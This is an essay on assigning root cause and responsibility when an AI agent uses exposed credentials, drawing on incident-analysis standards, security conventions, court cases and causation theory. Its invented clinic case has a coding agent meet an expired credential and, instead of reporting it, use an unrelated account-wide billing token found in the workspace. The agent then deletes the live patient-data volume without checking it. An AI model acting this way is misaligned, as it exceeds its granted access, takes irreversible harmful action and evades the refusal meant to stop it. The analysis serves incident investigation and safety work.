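# Assigning root cause when an AI agent uses credentials that were left exposed

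## Exposed credentials, agents and the meaning of root cause

Companies control access to their computer systems largely with credentials, which are passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of authorization. An exposed credential is one stored or published where people other than its intended users can read it, such as in a shared folder or on a public web page. When someone uses an exposed credential to do damage, investigators usually look for a root cause, meaning the cause to correct so that the event does not recur. They have usually identified the exposure as that cause. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, chooses its own steps and acts through tools. Some agents have searched for credentials that nobody gave them and used what they found. The companies that run agents, the companies that train them and the companies whose systems they enter disagree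 about whether the exposure is still the root cause in these cases.

### The clinic case

In an invented example, a small company sells appointment-booking software to medical clinics. It keeps a live copy of its system with real appointments and a test copy with made-up patients, both at the same hosting company. An engineer asks a coding agent to clear the test system and load fresh data. The agent's credential for the test system expired the night before, so the hosting company's server refuses the command.

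The agent searches the project folder for another credential instead of reporting the problem. It finds a token in an unrelated script that a former employee wrote to fetch the monthly storage bill. The agent uses the token in a command to delete a storage volume, which it assumes without checking is the test copy. The volume holds the live appointments. The server accepts the token and deletes the volume at once, and the next morning the clinics do not know which patients are coming.

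The booking company is the operator because it runs the agent and sets its task and permissions. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the hosting company is the service provider because its system accepted the credential. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer tests its own model. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it unlocks. Fetching a bill requires only permission to read billing records, but this token allowed any action in the account. Security engineers call the unneeded permissions excess privilege.

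### Four ways of coming by access

An operator can give an agent a credential. The agent can also find one in its workspace, meaning the files and settings the operator gave it access to, or elsewhere, such as on the public internet. Or it can extract one in an attack that breaks through a protection.

Credentials that the operator hands over raise fairly familiar questions. If the engineer had given the agent the account-wide token, people would argue about how much access the task needed, how clear the instructions were, and perhaps whether the agent had become a confused deputy, a program misled into using its authority for a purpose other than the one intended. Cases where an agent obtains credentials by attack are also comparatively clear. An agent that guesses a password, or exploits a software flaw to read a token from a server's memory, has defeated a protection, and it is hard to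 say that the owner left the credential exposed.

The dispute is sharpest over credentials the agent finds, in its workspace or elsewhere, because nobody granted the access and the agent broke nothing to get it. In the clinic case, the booking company opened the whole folder to the agent. One can argue that a token in that folder was available to the agent, much as a key on an office hook is available to the staff. One can also argue that the engineer opened the folder so that the agent could read code, and that being able to read a token is different from having permission to use it. The server's checks don't resolve this, because the server can check whether the token is valid but not why the sender holds it.

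Suppose the agent had instead searched the web and found a token that an unrelated company had published by mistake. The claim that the agent had permission would be much weaker, because the token's owner never dealt with the booking company. But the exposure would also be worse, because anyone could have used the token. Moving from the workspace to the open internet therefore strengthens both the case against the agent and the case against the owner.

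### The but-for test

The usual way to decide whether a factor caused a harm is the but-for test, under which a factor counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in the English and American law of crimes and civil wrongs. Engineers use the same test under other names. In the procedure in NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), the analyst puts the bad outcome at the top of a tree, adds every event, condition and failed barrier that came just before it, and repeatedly asks why each occurred. The analyst then removes any item whose correction would not have prevented the outcome.

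Applied to the clinic case, the test leaves a good deal on the tree.

| Take away this factor | What happens instead | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The token in the billing script | The agent's search turns up nothing | Booking company |
| The token's account-wide scope | The server refuses to delete the volume | Hosting company, or the booking company if narrower tokens were on offer |
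| Immediate deletion | Staff notice and restore the volume during a waiting period | Hosting company |
| The agent's freedom to run commands without approval | The engineer reads the command and stops it | Booking company |
| The agent's decision to look for another credential and use it | The agent reports the refusal and waits | Developer, through training; booking company, through instructions |
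| The agent's failure to check the volume | The agent sees live data and leaves it alone | Developer, through training; booking company, through instructions |
| The expired test credential | The agent clears the test system as asked | Booking company |

Every row passes the test if we assume that the engineer would have read the command carefully and that the staff would have noticed in time. The engineer's request would also pass, as would the founding of the booking company, though nobody would put the founding in an incident report. The test produces a list of candidates but does not rank them, so anyone who names one of them as the root cause has chosen it on some other ground.

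Accidents in complicated systems normally have several causes, according to *How Complex Systems Fail* by the physician Richard Cook. Such systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, applied this argument to software outages in *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. Official definitions also allow for more than one cause. NASA's overview says that an undesired outcome typically has multiple root causes, and *Root Cause Analysis*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, refers to "underlying causes".

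The but-for test can also exclude real causes. Suppose a second script in the folder held an equally broad token. Without the first token, the agent would have found the second and still deleted the appointments, so the token it actually used fails the test. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) has two assassins, one of whom shoots while the other stands ready to shoot if the first does not. David Lewis addressed the problem by following the chain of events between cause and effect. The delete command depended on the first token, and the deletion depended on the command, because the agent had stopped looking for other tokens once it sent the command. No such chain connects the second token to the deletion. In a company with dozens of stored tokens, removing any one of them might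 have changed nothing, so the factor worth testing is the habit of storing tokens in scripts.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent facing the same refusal might stop on one run and search for a token on the next. Lewis allowed for chance by asking whether the effect would have been much less likely without the supposed cause. An investigator who follows Lewis can count a factor as a cause even if removing it would not have guaranteed a better result.

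The phrase "contributing factor" has more than one meaning. In the ordinary sense, it covers any condition that helped to produce the event but that the investigation did not single out as the root cause. NASA's overview uses a stricter definition, under which a contributing factor may have helped to produce the outcome, but removing it would not by itself have prevented that outcome. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard for investigating incidents at the department's sites, similarly reserves "contributing cause" for conditions that, together with others, raise the likelihood of an incident but did not individually cause it. In the clinic case, a terse error message that omitted the expiry date would fit these stricter definitions. The agent's decision to use the token would not, because the appointments would have survived without that decision. A company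 that lists such a decision as a "contributing factor" may mean that the decision was not decisive, or only that the company preferred to put something else first.

### Three questions in one phrase

"The root cause was an exposed token" can describe what produced the event, what somebody should fix, or who should answer for the damage. Incident reports often merge these three meanings. The but-for test applies only to the first, and it identifies several causes.

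Definitions of root cause focus heavily on repair. The Department of Energy's standard defines root causes as the factors whose correction would prevent the same or similar incidents, and adds that they concern classes of deficiency, not single faults. NASA's overview gives the example of a blown fuse. Replacing the fuse fixes the immediate cause, and mending the short circuit fixes the cause before that, but if the wiring decayed because nobody budgeted for maintenance, other systems will fail in the same way. By that reasoning, the token in the billing script is not a root cause. An analyst would ask why nobody searched the company's files for stored tokens, or why a former employee's token still worked. The analyst would also ask whether the developer's training rewarded the agent for finishing a task over stopping to ask. NASA's later safety glossary (2018) ties root causes primarily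 to organisational factors and allows investigators to record the root cause as "undetermined" if no such factor stands out.

Investigators have to stop asking why at some point, and the rule for stopping strongly affects which cause they call the root. NASA's overview tells analysts to stop when they reach organisational causes, run out of data, or find a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. The Department of Energy's standard has a lighter category for less serious incidents, the "apparent cause", which must be something local management can fix. Both rules make sense for an organisation that wants to improve its own work, but they make the answer depend on who is investigating. The booking company can purge its files of tokens but cannot retrain the model. The hosting company can issue narrower tokens or delay deletions, while the developer can change how the model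 behaves when a server refuses it. Three honest investigations of the clinic case could therefore reach three different root causes. Once compensation or reputation is at stake, each company has a reason to emphasise what the others control, and its investigation may focus on that instead.

Who should be held responsible is a separate question. A waiting period before deletion might be the cheapest and most reliable fix in the table, but that would not show that the hosting company had wronged anybody. The law separates causation from liability, at least in form. On the conventional account in *Causation in the Law*, a court first asks whether the defendant's act was a cause in fact, and then whether it was a "proximate" cause, close enough to the harm to carry liability. Whether the second step is a finding of fact or a policy judgement is contested. A court also does not need to find a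 single root cause. When several acts were each necessary for a harm, each person who committed one can commonly be held liable for all of it. Some theorists have proposed formal measures that would divide responsibility by degree.

Cook would stop looking for a root cause. Cook argues that singling one out reflects a social need to blame something specific and has no basis in a technical understanding of failure. Cook also argues that it leads to poor repairs, because measures aimed at the last event before an accident guard against something that was already unlikely to happen again in the same form. Deleting only the token in the billing script would be such a repair. The objection has less force against the Department of Energy's version of root cause, which asks for classes of deficiency and would lead the analyst to look for every stored token. Cook's treatise is also a short list of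 propositions and does not compare organisations that name root causes with those that do not.

### Why blameless postmortems leave out the third question

Software companies write incident reports called postmortems. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root cause or causes, and the steps to prevent a repeat. In a blameless postmortem, the writers look for faults in the system rather than assigning personal fault, and they assume that everyone involved meant well and acted properly on the information they had. Google traces the practice to health care and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that, under international rules, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is likewise to prevent future accidents, not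 to apportion blame or liability.

Allspaw explained the practical reason for this in Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. The engineer who made the mistake knows most about what they did and when, what they saw, and what they assumed. If managers punish that engineer, the next one will keep quiet. Managers then know less about how the work is done, weaknesses stay hidden, and errors become more likely. Allspaw denied that withholding punishment lets engineers escape accountability, since those who feel safe become responsible for helping to prevent the next failure. Google says it is confident that the practice has brought it fewer outages, but gives no figures.

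These arguments are about human employees, and they do not all apply equally well to an agent. Google reasons that "you can't 'fix' people", so systems and processes have to be fixed instead. But a developer can retrain a model, so the agent's conduct can be fixed too, and an investigator can name it as a cause without accusing anybody. Fear of punishment is no reason to leave out the agent's conduct either, because a log shows the agent's commands whether or not anyone is willing to confess. The assumption of good intentions also fits an agent poorly. The investigation in the clinic case would need to find out whether the agent believed it was allowed to use the token, or had grounds to think it off limits and used it anyway, because the two call for different repairs.

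The case for not blaming the engineer or the former employee who left the token behind is as strong as ever. But Google and Etsy developed their blameless postmortems for colleagues who share an employer and want the same systems to work. The clinic case involves three companies with separate interests, plus the clinics, which would need more than a blameless postmortem to learn who owes them compensation.

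## The security convention that blames the misconfiguration (1975 to 2024)

Security engineers traced failures to the way systems grant authority long before any program could search for a password. Two papers about operating systems, published in 1975 and 1988, contain most of the reasoning behind the convention.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, surveyed the ways a computer can protect stored information from unauthorized use. One of their design principles, least privilege, holds that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from "an accident or error", according to the passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005). The principle also reduces the number of ways privileged programs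 can interact, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely.

The principle of least privilege is based on the expectation that programs and people will sometimes go wrong, and it makes whoever grants privileges responsible for limiting the harm. The billing token in the clinic case had excess privileges, so it violated the principle from the day someone created it, years before an agent read it. The violation would have been the same if a careless employee or a thief had later used the token.

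In the 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". In the clinic case, the principal is the booking company's account, so the hosting company's records would show that the booking company deleted its own data. The paper's glossary also defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that a system may accept as incontestable proof that whoever presents it is authorized. A modern access token works much the same way, except that anyone who can read it can copy it. Because the server checks only that the token is valid, an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat looks at how the token leaked and how much access it gave.

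### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the argument its best-known example. Norm Hardy called it a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. The compiler needed permission to write there, so the team gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because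 it held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and goes through the checks the compiler might have made. It could have refused to write to any other directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to SYSX, but nobody had invented that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could have refused to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the team added the licence. The team would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice this.

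Least privilege explains part of the failure, since the licence covered a whole directory and the compiler needed only one file in it, STAT. But even with a licence for STAT alone, a user could have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics. Hardy reminds readers who try other solutions that STAT needs protecting too. The deeper fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. The compiler was supposed to write debugging output on the user's authority, but the operating system allowed any write that either authority permitted.

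Hardy's colleagues first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs needed more than two, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy preferred capabilities, where the user would pass the compiler a ticket that both identified the output file and permitted writing to it. A user without permission to write to BILL would have had no ticket for it.

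Hardy does not assess the user's conduct or say whether the user meant harm. He clears the compiler because it ran correctly written code and had no way to express what each authority was for. The agent in the clinic case fits this analysis only in part. Like the compiler, it used authority granted for another purpose, but nobody gave it the token as an input, as the user gave the compiler a file name. An agent that reads a token inside a script for fetching bills also has evidence of what the token is for. An investigator would have to establish from the record whether the agent took that evidence into account.

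### Weaknesses without attackers

The convention later became part of the vocabulary engineers use to record their findings. The US non-profit organisation MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of over 900 kinds of flaw in software and hardware. Engineers use it alongside CVE, a catalogue of vulnerabilities found in particular products. The March 2024 version of MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* explains how to match a vulnerability to the weakness behind it, which it treats as the root cause. A weakness must be a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service. MITRE tells analysts not to mistake phrases such as "unauthorized user", which describe what an attack requires, for weaknesses. Under this guidance, analysts therefore cannot list the person who uses a leaked password as the root cause.

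MITRE's *CWE-798* and *CWE-522* come close to describing the token in the billing script. The first covers hard-coded credentials, including the "outbound" kind that a program carries to connect to another system. The second covers credentials that a product stores or transmits insecurely. Both mention a "devious employee" who might read a password and break in, but only in the notes to their code samples. Their remedies concern the product, and include encrypting the credential, moving it out of the code and restricting who can read the file. *CWE-798* also recommends that the receiving system limit each credential to the actions its legitimate user needs, which would have saved the clinics' appointments.

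The confused deputy has its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-441*, which describes an attacker who misuses the authority of one victim, the deputy, to reach another. *CWE-441* recommends that the deputy pass along the identity of whoever made the original request, so that the target can refuse it. A note adds that most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker could be seen as confused deputies, because the vulnerable program already has permission to run code or open files and the attacker only redirects it. If that is right, Hardy's defence of the compiler applies to a large share of hacked software.

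However, MITRE's root cause is that of a vulnerability, which exists whether or not anybody exploits it. An incident is an event with a victim, and it also raises the question of who did what. An engineer who copies a CWE label into an incident report as the root cause of the damage has identified the flaw but hasn't answered that question.

### A scheme that records an actor

The US telecoms company Verizon sorts the incidents in its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* using VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. For each incident, an analyst records the actor, the action, the asset affected and how it was affected. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) sets a rule that is nearly the reverse of MITRE's. The analyst does not list anyone as an actor whose only part was a contributory error. If an employee accidentally misconfigures an application and an outsider breaks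 in through it, only the outsider is a threat actor.

The choice affects the statistics. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors*, a chapter of the 2024 report, notes that misconfiguration had been declining as a cause of breaches for three years. One explanation it offers is that criminals may be finding the misconfigured systems themselves, which would put those breaches under Hacking instead of Error. The same open database would therefore count as its owner's error if a researcher reported it, but as hacking if a thief found it first.

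Being recorded as an actor in VERIS does not necessarily mean being blamed. Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, another chapter of that report, attributes 35% of breaches to insiders, but 73% of those breaches were errors, and the report's team did not want to hold the employees' "feet to the fire" over them. VERIS also does not count a business partner as the actor if an attacker merely passes through its systems, because a partner has to initiate the incident to be the responsible party. Under that rule, the hosting company in the clinic case would not be an actor, although its server carried out the deletion.

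VERIS has no obvious category for an AI agent. It recognises external actors, internal actors and partners, and its examples of internal actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff. The 2024 team joked that it would not be adding "Evil AGI" to the list. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* still describes the actor as whoever is behind the event, and its main findings on generative AI are about how it helps human attackers. An analyst filing the clinic case could try at least three of the entries defined in VERIS's *Threat Actions*.

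| The agent treated as | Actor | Action | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software | Internal: the engineer who ran it | Error, which includes malfunctions | Error excludes things done intentionally that later prove unwise, and the agent looked for a token on purpose |
| A trusted party | Internal: the agent | Misuse, meaning the use of entrusted privileges in an unintended way | The company entrusted the folder to the agent, but arguably not the token |
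| An intruder | External: the agent | Hacking, meaning intentional access without authorization that defeats a security mechanism | The agent was working for the victim, and the server accepted the token as valid |

The second entry seems the least strained, because Misuse can be non-malicious and covers a party that has some access and uses it beyond its intended purpose. That entry is much harder to defend when the agent uses a stranger's token from the open internet. VERIS separates Misuse from Hacking by whether the actor was granted the access or obtained it illegitimately, which is the point in dispute.

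### People who used what others left open

Security practice has excused processes that used exposed credentials, but it has not always excused people who did so. When the user was a person, a court could blame that person while engineers and regulators blamed the company that left the credential exposed.

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, broke into storage that the bank Capital One rented from Amazon's cloud business. Thompson sent requests to a misconfigured firewall, which relayed them to an internal service that issues temporary credentials. In Hardy's terms, the firewall was a confused deputy. The credentials allowed Thompson to list and read the bank's stored files and copy data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. This was closer to extracting a credential by attack than to finding one in a folder, but the bank's configuration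 errors made it possible.

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud and for correcting the deficiencies too slowly. In June 2022 a federal jury in Seattle convicted Thompson of wire fraud, five counts of unauthorized access to a protected computer and one count of damaging a protected computer. The jury acquitted Thompson of identity theft and access device fraud. The charges also covered intrusions into other Amazon customers' accounts, so the verdict and the fine did not concern exactly the same events. Still, neither the bank nor Thompson escaped responsibility because of the other's conduct.

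The data in Andrew Auernheimer's case was closer to public. In 2010 the phone company AT&T ran a web page where iPad owners logged in to their accounts. If a request contained the serial number of an iPad's SIM card, the page filled in the owner's email address without asking for a password. Daniel Spitler wrote a script that guessed serial numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer passed them to the news site Gawker. AT&T, which had exposed the data, switched the feature off and apologised to its customers, but it blamed the two men, calling them hackers who had maliciously exploited a convenience.

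Spitler pleaded guilty. In November 2012 a federal jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer of conspiracy to access a computer without authorization and of identity fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In April 2014 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit threw out the conviction because the prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey. The court did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime, but it remarked in a footnote that the trial had produced no evidence that the script got past a password or any other barrier in the code, and that AT&T had published the information unintentionally.

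These two American cases show that the convention was never a complete account of responsibility, though they can't show how often courts punish people who use what others have left open. Engineers could leave the intruder out of the root cause partly because police and prosecutors were there to deal with him or her. Nobody can prosecute an agent, and whether computer-crime law applies to the company that runs it or the one that trained it is a separate legal problem.

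### Why engineers kept the convention

The most practical argument for naming the exposure as the root cause is that its owner can fix it. A company can quickly remove a token from a script, but it cannot stop thieves from looking for one. MITRE's guidance recommends mapping root causes because the results show where money and policy can eliminate whole classes of vulnerability. MITRE's *Join the “Root Cause Mapping” Working Group!* (2024) reports that Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat, the security firm Rapid7 and the US cybersecurity agency CISA were among the organisations that had begun working together that year to improve the mapping. But an operator also controls its agent's instructions and permissions, so the same argument supports correcting those as well as the exposure.

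Engineers also assume that attackers are always present. MITRE's entry on hard-coded credentials calls it "almost certain" that malicious users will gain access to an account with a hard-coded password. On that assumption, the identity of the particular intruder hardly matters. If Thompson had not found Capital One's misconfigured firewall, someone else scanning for such firewalls might well have. The intruder then resembles the first of the two assassins in the philosophers' example of pre-emption, except that many others are ready to act instead of one. This argument applies almost fully to a token on a public web page, where an agent is just one of many potential users. It is much weaker for the token in the booking company's private folder. Outsiders could not read the folder, the employees had apparently left the token alone for years, and the agent may have been the only reader that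 would ever have used it.

The third argument is that an ordinary process could not have acted differently. Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten the billing records every time it was given the name BILL and the licence, so asking why it did not stop would have been pointless. An engineer could only change its code or its authority. An agent whose credential has expired can report the problem, request a new credential or search for another, and the same model may do different things on different runs. Legal writers use the term "voluntary intervening act" for a free choice that comes between an earlier fault and the harm. The convention did not require engineers to consider whether software could make such a choice.

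### Process, insider or intruder

If the agent is a process, then under the convention the fault clearly lies with whoever left the token readable and gave it too much scope. The agent's actions, like the compiler's, only explain how the event happened.

If the agent counts as an insider, an investigator has to consider its conduct as well as the owner's mistakes. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes the danger as an insider's use of "authorized access or understanding of an organization" to harm it. Companies limit what their employees can access, but also expect them not to use every credential they find. By that standard, the investigator would ask what the agent had been told about credentials and what it could have inferred from the script. The standard suits an agent working in its operator's own folder fairly well, but it offers little guidance on an agent that has obtained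 a stranger's token.

An agent in that position looks more like an intruder, and the cases of Thompson and Auernheimer suggest that people would then ask about the agent's conduct and the owner's security separately. But an intruder usually acts uninvited and for their own motives, whereas the agent is carrying out a task for a paying customer. A single agent could also move between these positions in one session, starting with a credential its operator supplied, then using one it found in the workspace, and finally one from the open internet. Which description an investigator chooses will depend largely on how they judge the agent's decision to search, and on whether a machine's decision can count as a cause the way a person's does.

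## Theories of cause when one link in the chain is a choice (1959 to 2025)

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote the best-known account of how somebody's later choice affects responsibility for an earlier fault. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they try to explain what judges mean when they say they settle causation by common sense. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two main principles in the book. When people single out one but-for cause as "the" cause, they look for something abnormal. They also give special weight to a free and deliberate human act, even one that was quite likely to happen.

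### A free, deliberate and informed act

In Hart and Honoré's example, one person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to go out when a second person, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Both acts pass the but-for test, but Hart and Honoré hold that only the second person caused the forest to burn. They would trace the fire to the cigarette if a light breeze had revived the flames instead. Under their rule, a later act normally breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed, and the person means to exploit the situation the earlier event created.

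The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, endorsed the rule in Kennedy (No 2), in which a drug user had injected himself under no pressure from the defendant. *Novus Actus and Beyond (2021)*, an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, argues that the rule fits many other decisions badly. It seems odd to call an addict's injection a model of free choice. Courts have found no break in the chain when a police officer, firing at a suspect, killed the person the suspect was using as a shield, even though the officer's shot was voluntary and negligent enough to support a civil claim. The article concludes that judges weigh several factors, including whether the later act was foreseeable.

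Other critics say that Hart and Honoré relied on their own feel for language and that "common sense" hides decisions about policy. Summers answers the first criticism by citing later experiments. In one, people given versions of the forest fire example rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind. This supports the rule as a description of how people think, but it doesn't show that courts or engineers should think that way.

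The rule has an exception for anyone who had a duty to guard against the act that followed. A watchman who leaves a gate open is still responsible when a thief gets in, because keeping thieves out was the watchman's job. Hart and Honoré treated providing an opportunity for harm as a separate causal notion, and the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that failing to prevent harm can create legal responsibility where there was a duty to prevent it. John Gardner's draft entry for the same encyclopedia discusses Dorset Yacht (1970), in which young offenders damaged some yachts after a government department took them on a seaside outing. Their conduct was predictable, so it did not break the causal chain back to the department, which had custody of them.

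Suppose a human contractor in the clinic case had found the billing token and deleted the volume, believing it to be the test copy. The contractor would have used the token deliberately but lost the appointments by mistake. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later actor breaks the chain only through serious fault, usually by intending the harm or being reckless about it, and negligence is not enough. The chain from the exposed token to the lost appointments would therefore hold unless the contractor was reckless in skipping the check. The answer could change if the harm under investigation were the unauthorised access itself, because the contractor intended that access. But the exception might then keep the booking company in the chain, since companies store tokens safely to prevent unauthorised use.

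When a human act breaks the chain, responsibility passes to the person who acted. If an agent takes the contractor's place, a company would have to answer for the agent's act, because an agent has no legal personality. In the clinic case, the booking company both operates the agent and owns the exposed token, so a break in the chain would either leave responsibility with that company or shift it to the developer. The rule matters much more when an agent uses a stranger's token, because then one party exposed the token and another operates the agent.

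### What the formula could require of a model

Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended a strong version of Hart and Honoré's rule, would not have accepted that a model cannot act freely just because its training determines what it does. *Novus Actus and Beyond* recounts that Williams denied the doctrine was a scientific theory about the universe and agreed that human behaviour has causes that people can study. The law uses "free" to rule out particular kinds of pressure, so the conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give an investigator something more definite to look for.

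A later act counts as free only if it does not result from threats, necessity or legal duty, and the earlier party did not supply the motive for it. The agent in the clinic case could have reported the refusal and stopped, and nothing threatened it. The former employee who left the token in the script gave the agent no reason to act, but the engineer did by asking it to clear the test system. The agent's act is therefore a better candidate for breaking the causal chain back to the former employee than the one back to the engineer.

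Deliberation would leave traces in the log. An agent that registered the refusal, searched for another credential and chose one did something different from a script that tries every string in a folder. If the agent wrote out its reasoning, that text is also evidence, provided it reflects what led to the command.

Whether the agent made an informed choice depends at least on whether it knew what the token was for and what the volume held. The agent had evidence of the token's purpose from the billing script, but it did not know that the volume held live appointments. An investigator could reasonably find that the agent was informed when it chose to use someone else's credential but not when it chose to delete the clinics' data.

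The list also requires a responsible agent, which excludes people who are very young, insane or very drunk. Investigators cannot settle from logs whether a model qualifies. If it does not, the closest legal comparison is probably a mechanism. In Gardner's draft for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who kills with a spring-gun, or through a person they have deceived or drugged, causes the death directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. By analogy, randomness in a model's output would not by itself stop whoever set it running from counting as the direct cause of the harm. The comparison is imperfect because someone who sets a spring-gun means to hurt an intruder, while the engineer meant only to refresh some test data.

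An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat can leave that last condition open. If the agent had an alternative, searched on purpose and had evidence that the token was meant for something else, its choice is a cause that somebody can try to correct. This doesn't settle whether the choice relieves anyone else of responsibility. Simester (2025) argues in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* that failing to prevent a harm cannot relieve another agent of causal responsibility for it. If Simester is right, whoever answers for the agent could not use the booking company's failure to remove the token as a defence.

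### Responsibility as a number

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the causal chain is either broken or whole. *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposed a measure that comes in degrees. It defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. The paper illustrates the measure with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, the result already depends on each winning vote, so k is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, no single vote was decisive, although the votes together produced the win. Five other voters must switch before one more switch would change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

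In the clinic case, suppose that the token's exposure, its broad scope and the agent's use of it were all necessary. Removing any one of them would have saved the appointments, so k is 0 for each. Each therefore scores 1, and the measure cannot rank them. The scores are also not shares of a whole, since they add up to 3.

Now suppose the folder held n equally broad tokens and the agent would have used any of them. The deletion depends on any one exposure only once the other n − 1 tokens are removed, so each exposure scores 1/n. The agent's use still scores 1, because the appointments survive if the agent uses none of the tokens. If there is instead one token and m agents, any of which would have used it, the exposure scores 1 and each agent's use scores 1/m.

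| Situation | Each exposure | Each agent's use |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one agent | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve tokens, one agent | 1/12 | 1 |
| One token, forty agents | 1 | 1/40 |
| Twelve tokens, forty agents | 1/12 | 1/40 |

The second row resembles a private folder full of old scripts, and the third resembles a token on a public web page. Each score applies to a single factor. A company that left all twelve tokens exposed could still have prevented the deletion by removing them all, so it cannot reduce its overall responsibility by leaving more.

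The result also depends on how the investigator models the events. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A simple model that records only who threw gives each child a score of 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Suzy 1 and Billy 0. If the investigator then excludes as unreasonable any scenario in which Billy's accurate throw misses, Suzy's score returns to 1/2.

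The same is true of the twelve tokens. If the causal model records which token the agent used, the score for that token's exposure rises from 1/12 to 1, and the scores for the other eleven fall to 0. The score of 1 relies on a scenario in which the agent doesn't have its first token and overlooks the others. If the agent would certainly have kept looking, that scenario is unreasonable and the score falls back to 1/12. The score therefore depends partly on how persistent the agent is, which an investigator could test by running it again.

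The measure also treats Hart and Honoré's forest fire differently. For Chockler and Halpern, the cigarette was a cause if the dying flames gave the second person the idea, but not if that person would have started a fire anyway. An agent that acted only because it came across a token resembles the person who got the idea from the flames, while one that would have obtained access by some other route resembles the person who would have started a fire anyway.

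Other measures give different numbers but do not break the tie. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the factors, but a factor that is necessary on its own still scores 1 whatever its weight. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among players in a game. A factor's share is the fraction of all possible orderings in which adding it completes the conditions for the outcome. Three factors that are all necessary get 1/3 each. With one agent and two interchangeable tokens, the agent gets 2/3 and each token's exposure gets 1/6, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1 and 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches how people allocate responsibility, though only qualitatively.

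### Blame and what the parties knew

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected, averaged over the situations it thought possible before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has a live bullet, the other nine have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullet. The marksman who fired the live bullet has responsibility 1, and the others have responsibility 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has blame 1/10.

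In the clinics case, suppose the agent judged from the folder that there was a one in five chance (an invented figure) that the volume held live appointments. Its use of the token has responsibility 1 for the loss if the volume is live and 0 if it is not, so its blame is 1/5. If it had checked the volume and still gone ahead, its blame would have been 1. Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use either what a party believed or what it should have known, and they give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. An investigator would have to decide whether an agent, like a doctor, should have checked. Finding out what the agent actually believed is an experimental problem, which Anthropic took up in 2026.

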